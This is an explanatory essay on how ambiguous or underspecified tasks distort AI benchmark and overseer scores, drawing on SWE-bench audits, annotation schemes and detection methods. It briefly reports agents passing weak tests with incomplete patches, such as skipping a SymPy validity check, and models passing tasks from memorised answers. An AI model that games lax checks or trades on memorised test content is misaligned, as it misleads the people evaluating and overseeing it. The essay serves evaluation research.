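# Removing ambiguous tasks from AI evaluations or correcting scores for them

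## What an ambiguous task does to a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Researchers run an AI system on the tasks and use the share it completes to estimate what it can do. This treats every failure as the system's fault, though some come from a flaw in the task. The description may omit something that the grading requires, or the grade may rest on one person's opinion where an equally competent person would have decided the other way. Evaluators deal with such tasks by filtering, which means removing them before computing the score, or by correction, which means keeping them and adjusting the score or the scoring rule to allow for the flaw.

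The choice arises for the scores of both agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, for instance by editing files and running commands) and overseers (people or models that judge whether an agent's work is acceptable).

### Hidden tests and reference answers

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a problem that a developer has since fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code, and edits the code. The evaluators then run two groups of tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. One group fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it catches edits that break something unrelated.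 The agent never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

The developer's fix is the reference answer, the expert solution or verdict against which evaluators score a system. To score an overseer, evaluators usually have people mark finished agent work as a success or a failure, then count how often the overseer gives the same verdict. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students reviewed recordings of AI agents operating phones, with two to four students on each run. Any two students agreed 88.4% of the time on average. When they disagreed, they discussed the run and settled on one label. The final labels became the standard for automated judges. Accuracy measured against these labels gives equal weight to runs on which the students agreed immediately and runs they had to discuss.

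Research on oversight depends even more on expert judgment. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed "sandwiching" experiments, in which a non-expert tries to supervise a model on a task they could not do or check alone, and an expert then judges the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) treats the expert's evaluation as an approximate upper bound on what correct supervision could achieve. That bound is inaccurate if the expert is wrong or if another expert would have disagreed.

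Overseer accuracy is the share of an overseer's verdicts that are right. Evaluators approximate it by measuring the share that match the reference answers.

### The scikit-learn task

OpenAI's post includes a task where failure can reveal very little about the agent. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that one of its text-processing functions accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it. In the issue, the user points to the relevant lines of code and asks whether they have missed something, but does not propose a fix. A programmer could reasonably make the argument work, remove it, or conclude that the behaviour was intended.

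The hidden test passes only if the code raises a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed, whenever someone uses the `copy` argument. The warning must also match a specific message, including the version in which the argument became obsolete and the version in which support for it will end. The developers chose that message in a discussion of the fix that the agent can't see. An agent that made `copy` work, which is arguably what the user wanted, would fail. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

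This task is underspecified, meaning that its description leaves out something that the grading requires and that nobody could reasonably infer. Many terse tasks are not underspecified, because the missing details can be inferred. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type, it gave its investigators the whole code repository, because nearby code and project conventions often settle what a short description leaves open (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). A task is ambiguous if competent people can reasonably disagree about what it asks for, or about whether a given result meets it. Underspecified tasks are the main case, but a fully described task can also be ambiguous if grading it requires judgement.

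### Which way each fault moves the score

A vague description or an overly strict test can only turn passes into failures, which lowers the score, at least for an agent that has only the description to go on. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after screening the original benchmark for such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description. A working solution that uses any other name crashes on import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality missing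 from the description. One such task came from a fix for three separate issues, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed, so they can't be used as a fault rate for the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the same caution.

Whether to blame the description or the test is often a matter of taste, because an evaluator could fix the mismatch by changing either one. OpenAI classified the three-issue kind of mismatch under "wide" tests in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, and renamed the category "underspecified prompts" in its SWE-Bench Pro audit.

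Ambiguous tasks usually lower a model's score, but they may not if the model saw the missing details in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them depend on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework. It had evidently seen the release notes in training. In such cases, the score partly measures what the model remembers.

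Tests that are too lax have the opposite effect, raising the score by accepting incomplete or wrong work. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with integer coordinates crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. An agent stopped the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The tests passed, but the library now accepted points that do have imaginary coordinates, which the developer's fix still rejects. Wang et al. studied three agents on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that weak tests inflated the agents' scores by 6.2 percentage points.

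Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a larger figure by generating harder tests for the same benchmark. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and about one in five patches that had previously passed now failed. Their work also shows how easily a fix for lax tests can produce overly strict ones. Before the main evaluation, they inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch (see *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). They revised or dropped those tests. Otherwise, some of the drop in scores would have come from rejecting correct patches.

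A benchmark can contain both kinds of invalid test, those that reject correct work and those that accept incomplete work. Their errors can offset each other, so the total score can look about right while many individual grades are wrong. An audit of failures alone can't show whether the score is too high or too low, because it misses the incomplete work that passed.

A disputed reference answer usually lowers the overseer's score. Suppose an overseer is right on 90 of 100 accept-or-reject decisions, the expert who supplied the reference answers is wrong on 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the 10 decisions the expert got wrong, the overseer loses credit for about nine correct answers and gains credit for about one incorrect answer. It earns credit for 81 of the other 90, so its measured accuracy is 82%, eight points below its true accuracy.

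Studies of relabelled data mostly fit this. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), the measured performance of nine models rose when expert-checked labels replaced the originals. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined 1,892 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that all 66 classifiers in a set got wrong. Among the images with a clear relabelling, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% in the collection as a whole.

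The word "usually" is needed because the overseer's mistakes can be related to the expert's. If the overseer in the example had been wrong on exactly the 10 items where the expert was wrong, it would have scored 100%. This is a concern when models supply both the verdicts and the reference answers. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), model judges tried to name the step at which 47 failed agent runs had gone wrong. The judges fell into two lineages with different biases, so agreement between them overstated their reliability unless it was computed across lineages. The size of the effect is also hard to guess from the number of bad labels. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of deliberately difficult images, Guo found that 32% of the images drawn from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring those ImageNet images changed the best model's accuracy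 by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Mistaken experts and open questions

An item may be "disputed" because it has one right answer and the expert got it wrong, or because it has several defensible answers and the expert picked one. These cases call for different treatment.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has a clear case of expert error. A web agent had to go to the item on a page whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It went to one showing a screenshot of a phone display, and human annotators marked the run a success. They were wrong, and anyone who looks again can see it. When an expert rechecked 30 runs that the annotators had accepted, the expert rejected eight. (One expert's recheck is itself fallible, of course, but a phone screenshot is still not a desktop one.)

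In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), agents had to choose which software tools to call to answer a query, and a program scored their choices against a reference list. The program sometimes disagreed with human annotators because an agent had called reasonable extra tools that were not on the list. Agreement was lowest, at 85.0%, on tasks with optional steps, where it is hard to say whether an agent should have taken the step. Reviewing these tasks again doesn't settle the question, and writing a stricter rule would amount to choosing an answer.

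Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the difference into a simple model. In the ordinary case, the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the item's true label and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is error. The error may come from a hard item, a careless annotator or a bad afternoon, but there is a $\mu_j$ to find, and better annotators or more of them will generally get closer to it. In the other case each annotator has a separate target,

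$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how that annotator reads the item. More annotators now give a sharper picture of how opinion divides. They don't converge on a verdict that makes the minority wrong, and calling the majority view "true" is a decision by the evaluator.

Counting disagreements is not enough to tell the cases apart. For the dataset behind *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs of sentences, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. A label was probably a slip if the annotator who gave it now rejected it, and probably not if that annotator still defended it. Using these data, Chew and colleagues found that labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus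 as labels on other items, but only 0.68 times the odds of being an error by the annotator's own later judgement. They identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which probably accounts for some of the ninefold difference. Still, much of what looks like error when only one answer is permitted seems to be people standing by a different reading.

A rating form that accepts only one answer can distort the score further. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one, which then looks like a firm opinion. Recording every answer the rater finds reasonable (the rater's response set) would distinguish this rater from one who finds only one answer reasonable.

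An ambiguous item can't be fixed by relabeling, as a mislabeled one can, because it has no single correct label. *RePOPE* (2025), a revision of a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, therefore corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items.

### One overseer, four scores

In an invented example, an overseer accepts or rejects the work on 100 agent tasks. Seventy are clear, and the overseer's verdict is right on 63 of them. The other 30 are ambiguous. On 12 of these, either verdict is defensible. On the other 18, reviewers may well disagree at first, but a careful panel would settle on one verdict, and the overseer gives that verdict on 11.

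The evaluators' only expert has judged all 100 tasks and is right about the clear ones. The overseer agrees with her on 17 of the 30 ambiguous tasks. There are four possible scores, depending on the rule for scoring ambiguous tasks.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the single expert | (63 + 17) / 100 | 80% | How often does the overseer decide as this expert does? |
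| Ambiguous tasks removed | 63 / 70 | 90% | How often is the overseer right on clear tasks? |
| Any defensible verdict credited | (63 + 12 + 11) / 100 | 86% | How often does the overseer give a verdict that a careful panel could accept? |
| Only tasks with one right verdict | (63 + 11) / 88 | 84% | Where there is a right verdict, how often does the overseer give it? |

The 80% is the hardest to interpret, because the 13 disagreements on ambiguous tasks can come about in different ways. If the expert always gave the verdict the panel would have given, seven of the 13 are the overseer's mistakes, and neither party was wrong in the other six. But the total is also 13 if the expert was wrong on three of the 18 tasks that have a right verdict, and the overseer made the same mistake on one of those three and matched her on seven of the 12 open tasks. We can't tell from her verdicts alone which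 of these happened.

The 86% includes 12 points that every overseer gets automatically. Tossing a coin for every verdict would score 56% on average under that rule, and 50% under each of the others. The 84% leaves out those 12 points but keeps the hard cases, where this overseer got 11 out of 18 right, or 61%, which is not far above chance. The 90% is a good measure of performance on clear tasks, but it doesn't reflect this weakness on hard ones.

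Real data can show a similar gap. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built a model judge to detect whether an agent running a security test had broken the client's rules. Five human annotators labelled 100 agent runs, and their majority vote was the reference answer. The judge matched the majority on 91 runs. It matched 67 of the 68 runs where the annotators were unanimous (98.5%) and 24 of the 32 where they disagreed (75%). The researchers had access to these runs while developing the judge, so all of these figures may overstate its accuracy. An evaluator could honestly report 91% or 98.5%. Calculating the equivalents of the 86% and the 84% would require knowing which of the 32 contested runs have a right verdict that some annotators missed and which have no single right verdict, and a split vote does not show this.

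## How ambiguous tasks are found and removed

In 2024, OpenAI had annotators screen SWE-bench for ambiguous tasks by hand. It published every annotator's labels, so other researchers could check the screening and use the labels to test cheaper methods.

### The SWE-bench Verified screening

OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience examine 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. The developers didn't need to know the 12 projects the tasks came from in advance, but they had time to study the code.

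Three annotators judged each task separately. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked them to imagine an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the code but can't ask for clarification. Each annotator gave one severity label to the description and another to the tests:

| Label | Description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | Accept every possible solution |
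| 1 | Some blanks, but there is a sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, and unclear what success would look like | May reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

The instructions include the scikit-learn task with the ignored `copy` argument as an example of a task rated 2 for its description and 3 for its tests. Annotators also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem.

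OpenAI used the highest of the three annotators' labels for the description and the highest for the tests. It dropped the task if either of these was 2 or 3, or if any annotator had reported another major problem. A single annotator could therefore remove a task that the other two considered sound.

Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified description and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% of the tasks were removed, so at least 31% of all tasks must have had both faults. That is at least four in five of the tasks with underspecified descriptions, which makes sense if the two labels often describe the same mismatch between description and tests.

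About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many of the tasks that would take more than an hour as it could, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark, though some of the increase may be due to an easier mix of tasks.

The form included a direct question about whether the tests would reject good work, but annotators who thought the tests would accept bad work mostly had to report this under "other issues". The set kept many of the lax tests that Wang and colleagues later measured. Annotators were also told to look at the developer's fix before rating the description, and a description tends to look clearer to someone who already knows the answer.

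### Why one vote removes too much

Suppose each annotator wrongly flags a sound task with probability $p$, independently of the others. The task survives only if all three leave it alone, so the chance of losing it is

$$1-(1-p)^3,$$

which is 27% when $p$ is 10%. The rule is also good at catching real faults. If each annotator notices a given fault 70% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them does.

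At these rates, in a hypothetical set of 400 faulty and 600 sound tasks, removing every task with at least one flag would eliminate 389 faulty tasks but also 163 sound ones. Of the 448 tasks left, 11 (2.4%) would be faulty. Requiring at least two flags would remove only 17 sound tasks but leave 86 faulty ones, or 13% of the remaining tasks.

OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably "overzealous", but says it accepted this to be confident about the tasks it kept.

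The rule is most likely to remove tasks that call for some interpretation, including those whose tests would have treated any reasonable reading fairly. Three annotators are more likely to disagree about a description that leaves room for interpretation, and the strictest score decides. If two annotators give the description a 1 because they see a sensible reading, and the third gives it a 2, the task is removed.

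### What the screening missed

At the rates in the example, this rule would leave about one faulty task in forty. SWE-bench Verified turned out to have many more.

An early estimate came from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the figure to 10%. They gave a final estimate of 5 to 10%. They were deliberately strict in judging tasks. For example, they counted one task as faulty because its issue described a failure with negative hours but its tests also checked negative minutes.

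In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. Another team rechecked whatever they flagged. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, that is 16% of the benchmark.

This is higher than Epoch AI's estimate, probably because of differences in how many people looked at each task and what they counted as a fault. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference, since Brand and Denain sampled tasks that every top submission had failed, where faults should be at least as common, and still judged only 35% of them invalid. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, got an even higher figure by having two language models compare each description with its tests. Both models rated the tests as too strict in 23% of the tasks.

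Three annotators with a veto each still let many faults through, probably in part because their mistakes were not independent, as they were in the example. They all read the same fix and the same tests, and a function name like `get_annotation` looks natural to anyone who has just read the code that introduces it. It is also much harder to imagine every sound solution that a test might reject than to notice one that already exists, and few existed in August 2024, when the best agents solved only 20% of SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly says of a later benchmark that, as agents improve, they run into faults that earlier agents never reached.

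The screening therefore discarded some sound tasks and kept some faulty ones. A stricter voting rule would have discarded more sound tasks and done little to catch faults that all the annotators overlooked.

### Tasks that reward memory

Underspecified tasks reward models that have seen the answers, which is the strongest reason to remove them rather than keep them and adjust the score. A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to contamination because its projects, fixes and release notes are all public.

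To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. A judge model rated the replies. When a reply suggested strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. All three models reproduced either the developer's fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of the task's description and the new pattern that the developers had used to validate usernames.

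Such memories help most on underspecified tasks, because a capable model can pass a clear task without them. As models approach the maximum score on the clear tasks, the underspecified ones account for more of the remaining difference between their scores.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 84 are sound and 16 are underspecified. Two equally capable models each solve 80 of the sound tasks, but one also passes eight of the underspecified tasks from memory, so they score 88% and 80%. Dividing both scores by the share of sound tasks gives 105% and 95%, while removing the 16 underspecified tasks gives both models 95%. Applying the same correction to every model's score only works if all models fail the underspecified tasks equally often, which isn't the case when contamination helps some models pass them.

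The size of the effect in practice is less certain. OpenAI's questioning shows that the models had seen some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. A model can also pass an underspecified test by guessing well. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that nearly all the top submissions pass, even though the tests require an arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message. They take this as a sign that agents tend to make the choice needed to pass. Memorization could also explain the result, and they leave separating the two explanations to future work.

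When *BenchChecker* (2026) left out the tasks its detector flagged as contaminated, the success rates of the top ten submissions fell by more than 20% of their original value on medium-difficulty tasks. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the tasks before. Some of the drop may have occurred because the contaminated tasks were easier.

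Filtering out ambiguous tasks also leaves in the clear tasks that a model has memorised. Because of both problems, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

To prevent underspecification, each task description in SWE-Bench Pro comes with a list of requirements and the names of any new interfaces. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's public set of 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it and published the results in July 2026.

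An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents investigated these, running tests and working out why models had failed. After several such passes, a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark).

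OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, lax tests, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers' categories overlapped with those from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The two sets differed most on lax tests, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

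OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. That figure could leave out broken tasks among the 445 that passed the filter, which nobody examined as closely. But the engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged, which may have made them quicker to find fault. "Not broken" was not their most common verdict on any flagged task.

An independent audit of the whole set, described briefly in a forum comment, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This estimate leaves out lax tests, which make a task easier, while OpenAI's figures include them. Without the tasks whose main fault was a lax test, OpenAI's figures fall to 23% for the agent-assisted review and 25% for the engineers, which is closer to the audit's estimate.

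A filter can miss gaps in task descriptions, as Dan and colleagues found when they produced a repaired version of the benchmark for Scale AI and Reflection AI. Their last round of automated audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them, about two hours per task, and rejected the flags on 45. The flags led them to add missing requirements to 25 descriptions. A final pass over the whole set added missing requirements to 94 more. Some of those may be details that a good engineer would have inferred, but the flags hadn't led the reviewers to most of the gaps.

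The team repaired or discarded 141 tasks, 19% of the benchmark, because the tests required something that the description didn't state. They repaired or discarded 480 tasks in total, but that total is a poor measure of ambiguity because about half of those tasks had faults in the grading setup, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary.

### Asking language models to find the faults

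Expert review takes two hours per task, which is too long for the largest collections. For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 32,000 programming tasks for training agents and used language models to screen the descriptions. To choose a screening method, they tried to reproduce the human clarity labels on OpenAI's 1,699 tasks.

A detector's precision is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty, and its recall is the share of faulty tasks that it flags. The most balanced prompt had a precision of 66% and a recall of 40%, but the researchers chose one with a precision of 83% and a recall of 10% to avoid discarding good tasks. On OpenAI's 1,699 tasks, the chosen prompt would find about 65 of the 650 with underspecified descriptions and wrongly flag 13 others. Its output matched the human label on 65% of tasks, compared with 62% for a detector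 that flags nothing.

The chosen prompt gave the model the description, the developer's fix and the tests. A similar prompt without the fix and tests had a recall of 24%. A description may look clearer to a model that can see the answer, and the same may have been true for OpenAI's annotators.

Recall is low here partly because the models had to match the strictest of three human labels, so a model that agreed with the two more lenient annotators was marked wrong. The choice of standard probably matters a good deal. An earlier labelling tool called SPICE agreed with the majority of annotators on the clarity of 87.3% of 110 tasks, according to Aggarwal and Hu. When Badertdinov and colleagues used the SPICE prompt on all 1,699 tasks and compared the results with the strictest label, agreement was 66%. The tasks and the rest of the setup also differed, so the change of standard can't explain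 the whole difference.

Aggarwal and Hu got much better results by asking a narrower question. They told the models to imagine competent developers who had read the description but not the tests or the original fix, and asked whether every correct solution these developers might write would pass the tests. Each model had to list what the tests require, mark each requirement as settled or open, and, for each open one, describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. A task counted as faulty only if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged it.

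This method flagged 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had identified as too strict, and 4 of 94 that were known to be fine. But these were easy cases, since all three of OpenAI's annotators had objected to the tests for many of the faulty tasks, and at least 90% of top submissions solved each of the sound ones. The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how common faults are. If 16% of tasks are faulty and the error rates stay the same, it will be about one in five. The models also can't see the repository, where an existing convention might settle a detail that the description leaves open.

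To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more solutions through, so they also made Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and there 29% passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the solutions they inspected had missed a case that the original test correctly checked.

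The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flags are informative. Some of the 61% of rejected solutions may still be wrong, because a loosened test can accept incorrect work. If all of that 61% were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

A model can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests models on faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged, and gives credit only if the model identifies the fault. Counting any flag as a detection overstated recall by as much as 54 percentage points. An agent based on GPT-5.4 found the right fault in 35 to 60% of cases. Identifying the right fault matters most for repairing tasks, but it also matters for filtering them, because a model that flags a faulty task for a mistaken reason could just as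 easily flag a sound one.

Filtering is easier when there is a precise test for ambiguity. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", looking for models that answered yes to both or no to both. Ambiguous questions could also produce this pattern, so they used a two-stage automated filter to discard any pair where giving the same answer twice would not be a contradiction. This left 4,834 pairs.

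One model's response to a question that had passed the filter included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,650 pairs of places that were nearly aligned, for instance at almost the same longitude when the question was about latitude. The main findings held. For research like this, showing that a result survives a stricter selection may be more useful than trying to make the filter perfect.

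### Looking at who gets an item right

Another approach is to check which models answer a question correctly, without analyzing its text. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound question. If stronger models are marked wrong more often, the answer key may be faulty.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a method that psychologists developed for exams. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In their version, the probability that model $m$ gives the answer in the key to question $i$ is

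$$P(y_{im}=1)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model's ability is $\theta_m$, and the question's difficulty is $b_i$. The value $a_i$ controls how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. A very weak model matches the key with probability $c_i$, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability $d_i$.

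A hard but sound question has a high $b_i$, and its $d_i$ is still close to 1. With a wrong key, even the strongest models keep missing. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare how well the two versions explain the results:

$$\Delta\ell_i=\ell_i(d_i=0)-\ell_i(d_i=1).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the average log-likelihood, a measure of fit. When $d_i$ is 0, the formula becomes $c_i(1-\sigma)$, which falls as ability rises. A positive $\Delta\ell_i$ therefore means that stronger models are less likely to give the answer in the key.

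They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks, including several that test overseers by having them pick the best of two or more answers. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. Of all 874 items with a positive score, 81% had either a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The rest numbered more than 18,000, which implies that the method finds a little over half of the bad items. A language model judged which keys were wrong, so the precision measures agreement with that model, not with experts.

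The method finds ambiguous items less easily than mislabelled ones. Ambiguous items are concentrated towards the bottom of the list of suspects, which largely explains why wrong keys become less common further down. This makes sense because strong models all give answers that differ from a wrong key, but on an ambiguous item they may split between the acceptable answers.

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses simpler statistics, such as the correlation between success on one question and the total score. If the total score measures a single ability, this correlation should not be negative, so a question with a negative correlation is worth checking. According to a summary by Stanford AI Lab, experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and 84% were invalid in the benchmark where the method worked best. Different statistics found different faults, and no statistic found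 all 88 of the known invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The same researchers had OpenAI's o1 model review 100 GSM8K questions, and its flags were right 98% of the time. This result provides almost no evidence about how well o1 detects ambiguity, because only one of the about 30 invalid questions was ambiguous. Another 28 had grading problems, such as a program rejecting "$4.00" because the answer key said "4".

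These methods differ in what they look for and in who decides whether they were right, so their results are only loosely comparable:

| Detector | Looks for | Precision | Recall | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues, most balanced prompt | Vague descriptions | 66% | 40% | Strictest of three annotators |
| Badertdinov and colleagues, chosen prompt | Vague descriptions | 83% | 10% | Strictest of three annotators |
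| Aggarwal and Hu | Overly strict tests | 96% on easy cases | 89% on easy cases | Earlier audits and agents' results |
| Land and Bikel | Wrong or disputable keys | 81% | Roughly 55% | A language model |
| *Fantastic Bugs* | Any invalid question | Up to 84% of the top 50 | Not comparable | Experts |

Response patterns are poorly suited to finding the worst underspecified agent tasks. If a test requires a message that nobody could guess, every agent fails it, which leaves no pattern to analyse. Before fitting their curves, Land and Bikel had to set aside the items on which every generative model gave the same answer. Contamination can make the problem worse, because if the strongest models are also the ones that have memorised the missing detail, the task will look hard but sound.

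After removing bad items from the score, evaluators can still use them to test what a model has seen. Land and Bikel tested a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that agreed with the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Contamination or training aimed too closely at the benchmark could explain this. OpenAI used GPT-5.2's success on near-impossible tasks in a similar way.

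### Tasks written from scratch

Many of the faults in SWE-bench arise because developers wrote its issues and tests for each other, without expecting anyone to use them for evaluation. Writing new tasks for that purpose ought to help. DeepSWE takes this approach, with 113 original programming tasks and hand-written tests meant to accept any working solution.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still classed 29 of the 113 tasks as underspecified. Its method starts with solutions that passed the official tests. An AI agent compares each solution with the task description and writes new tests for anything the solution seems to have missed. It keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes. When a solution fails a new test, the researchers attribute the failure to the description if it doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models skip it.

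One DeepSWE task requires a program to write its output to a file, with the format and the file name separated by a colon. The description doesn't specify what should happen if the file name itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles this case, but many of the agents' solutions don't.

But Yao and colleagues use "underspecified" differently from OpenAI. In SWE-bench, the hidden tests check for the missing requirement, so good work fails. In DeepSWE, the official tests don't check for it, so the omission doesn't lower an agent's score until someone adds stricter tests. The majority rule is also only a rough guide to what a reader could infer. The researchers point out that agents may understand an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because training hasn't rewarded behaviour that nobody tests.

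The official DeepSWE tests, by contrast, tend to be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one piece of each reference solution and ran the official tests on what was left. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution got full marks. Anyone who tightens those tests will have to decide what the task descriptions required, and the descriptions of the 29 underspecified tasks don't make that clear.

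## How removal changes what the score measures

After evaluators remove ambiguous tasks, the score measures performance on clear ones. Readers may want to know something broader, such as how often an agent can fix the bugs that users report. The target population is the set of tasks an evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. If the remaining tasks differ systematically from the target population, the resulting error is called selection bias, and it persists even if every remaining task is graded perfectly.

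### The size of the bias

Suppose that a share $w$ of the target population is ambiguous, and that a system scores $c$ on the clear tasks and $a$ on the ambiguous ones. Its score on the whole population is

$$S=(1-w)c+wa.$$

Filtering leaves only $c$, which differs from $S$ by

$$c-S=w(c-a).$$

In the invented example, 30 of the overseer's 100 tasks were ambiguous. The overseer gave an acceptable verdict on 63 of the 70 clear tasks (90%) and on 23 of the 30 ambiguous ones (76.7%). The bias is 0.30 × (90 − 76.7) = 4 points, the gap between the 90% and the 86% in the table of scores.

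The bias from removing the ambiguous tasks depends on how the evaluator would have scored them. Scored against the single expert, the overseer was right on only 17 of the 30, so the filtered score is 10 points too high. If either verdict had been defensible on all 30, the overseer would have got full marks on them, and the filtered score would have been 3 points too low.

Removing ambiguous tasks does not bias the score if the system does equally well on clear and ambiguous tasks. It also causes no bias if the evaluator is making claims only about clear tasks, for example because a company plans to give an agent only work orders that an engineer has already spelled out. The target population then contains no ambiguous tasks, so $w$ is zero.

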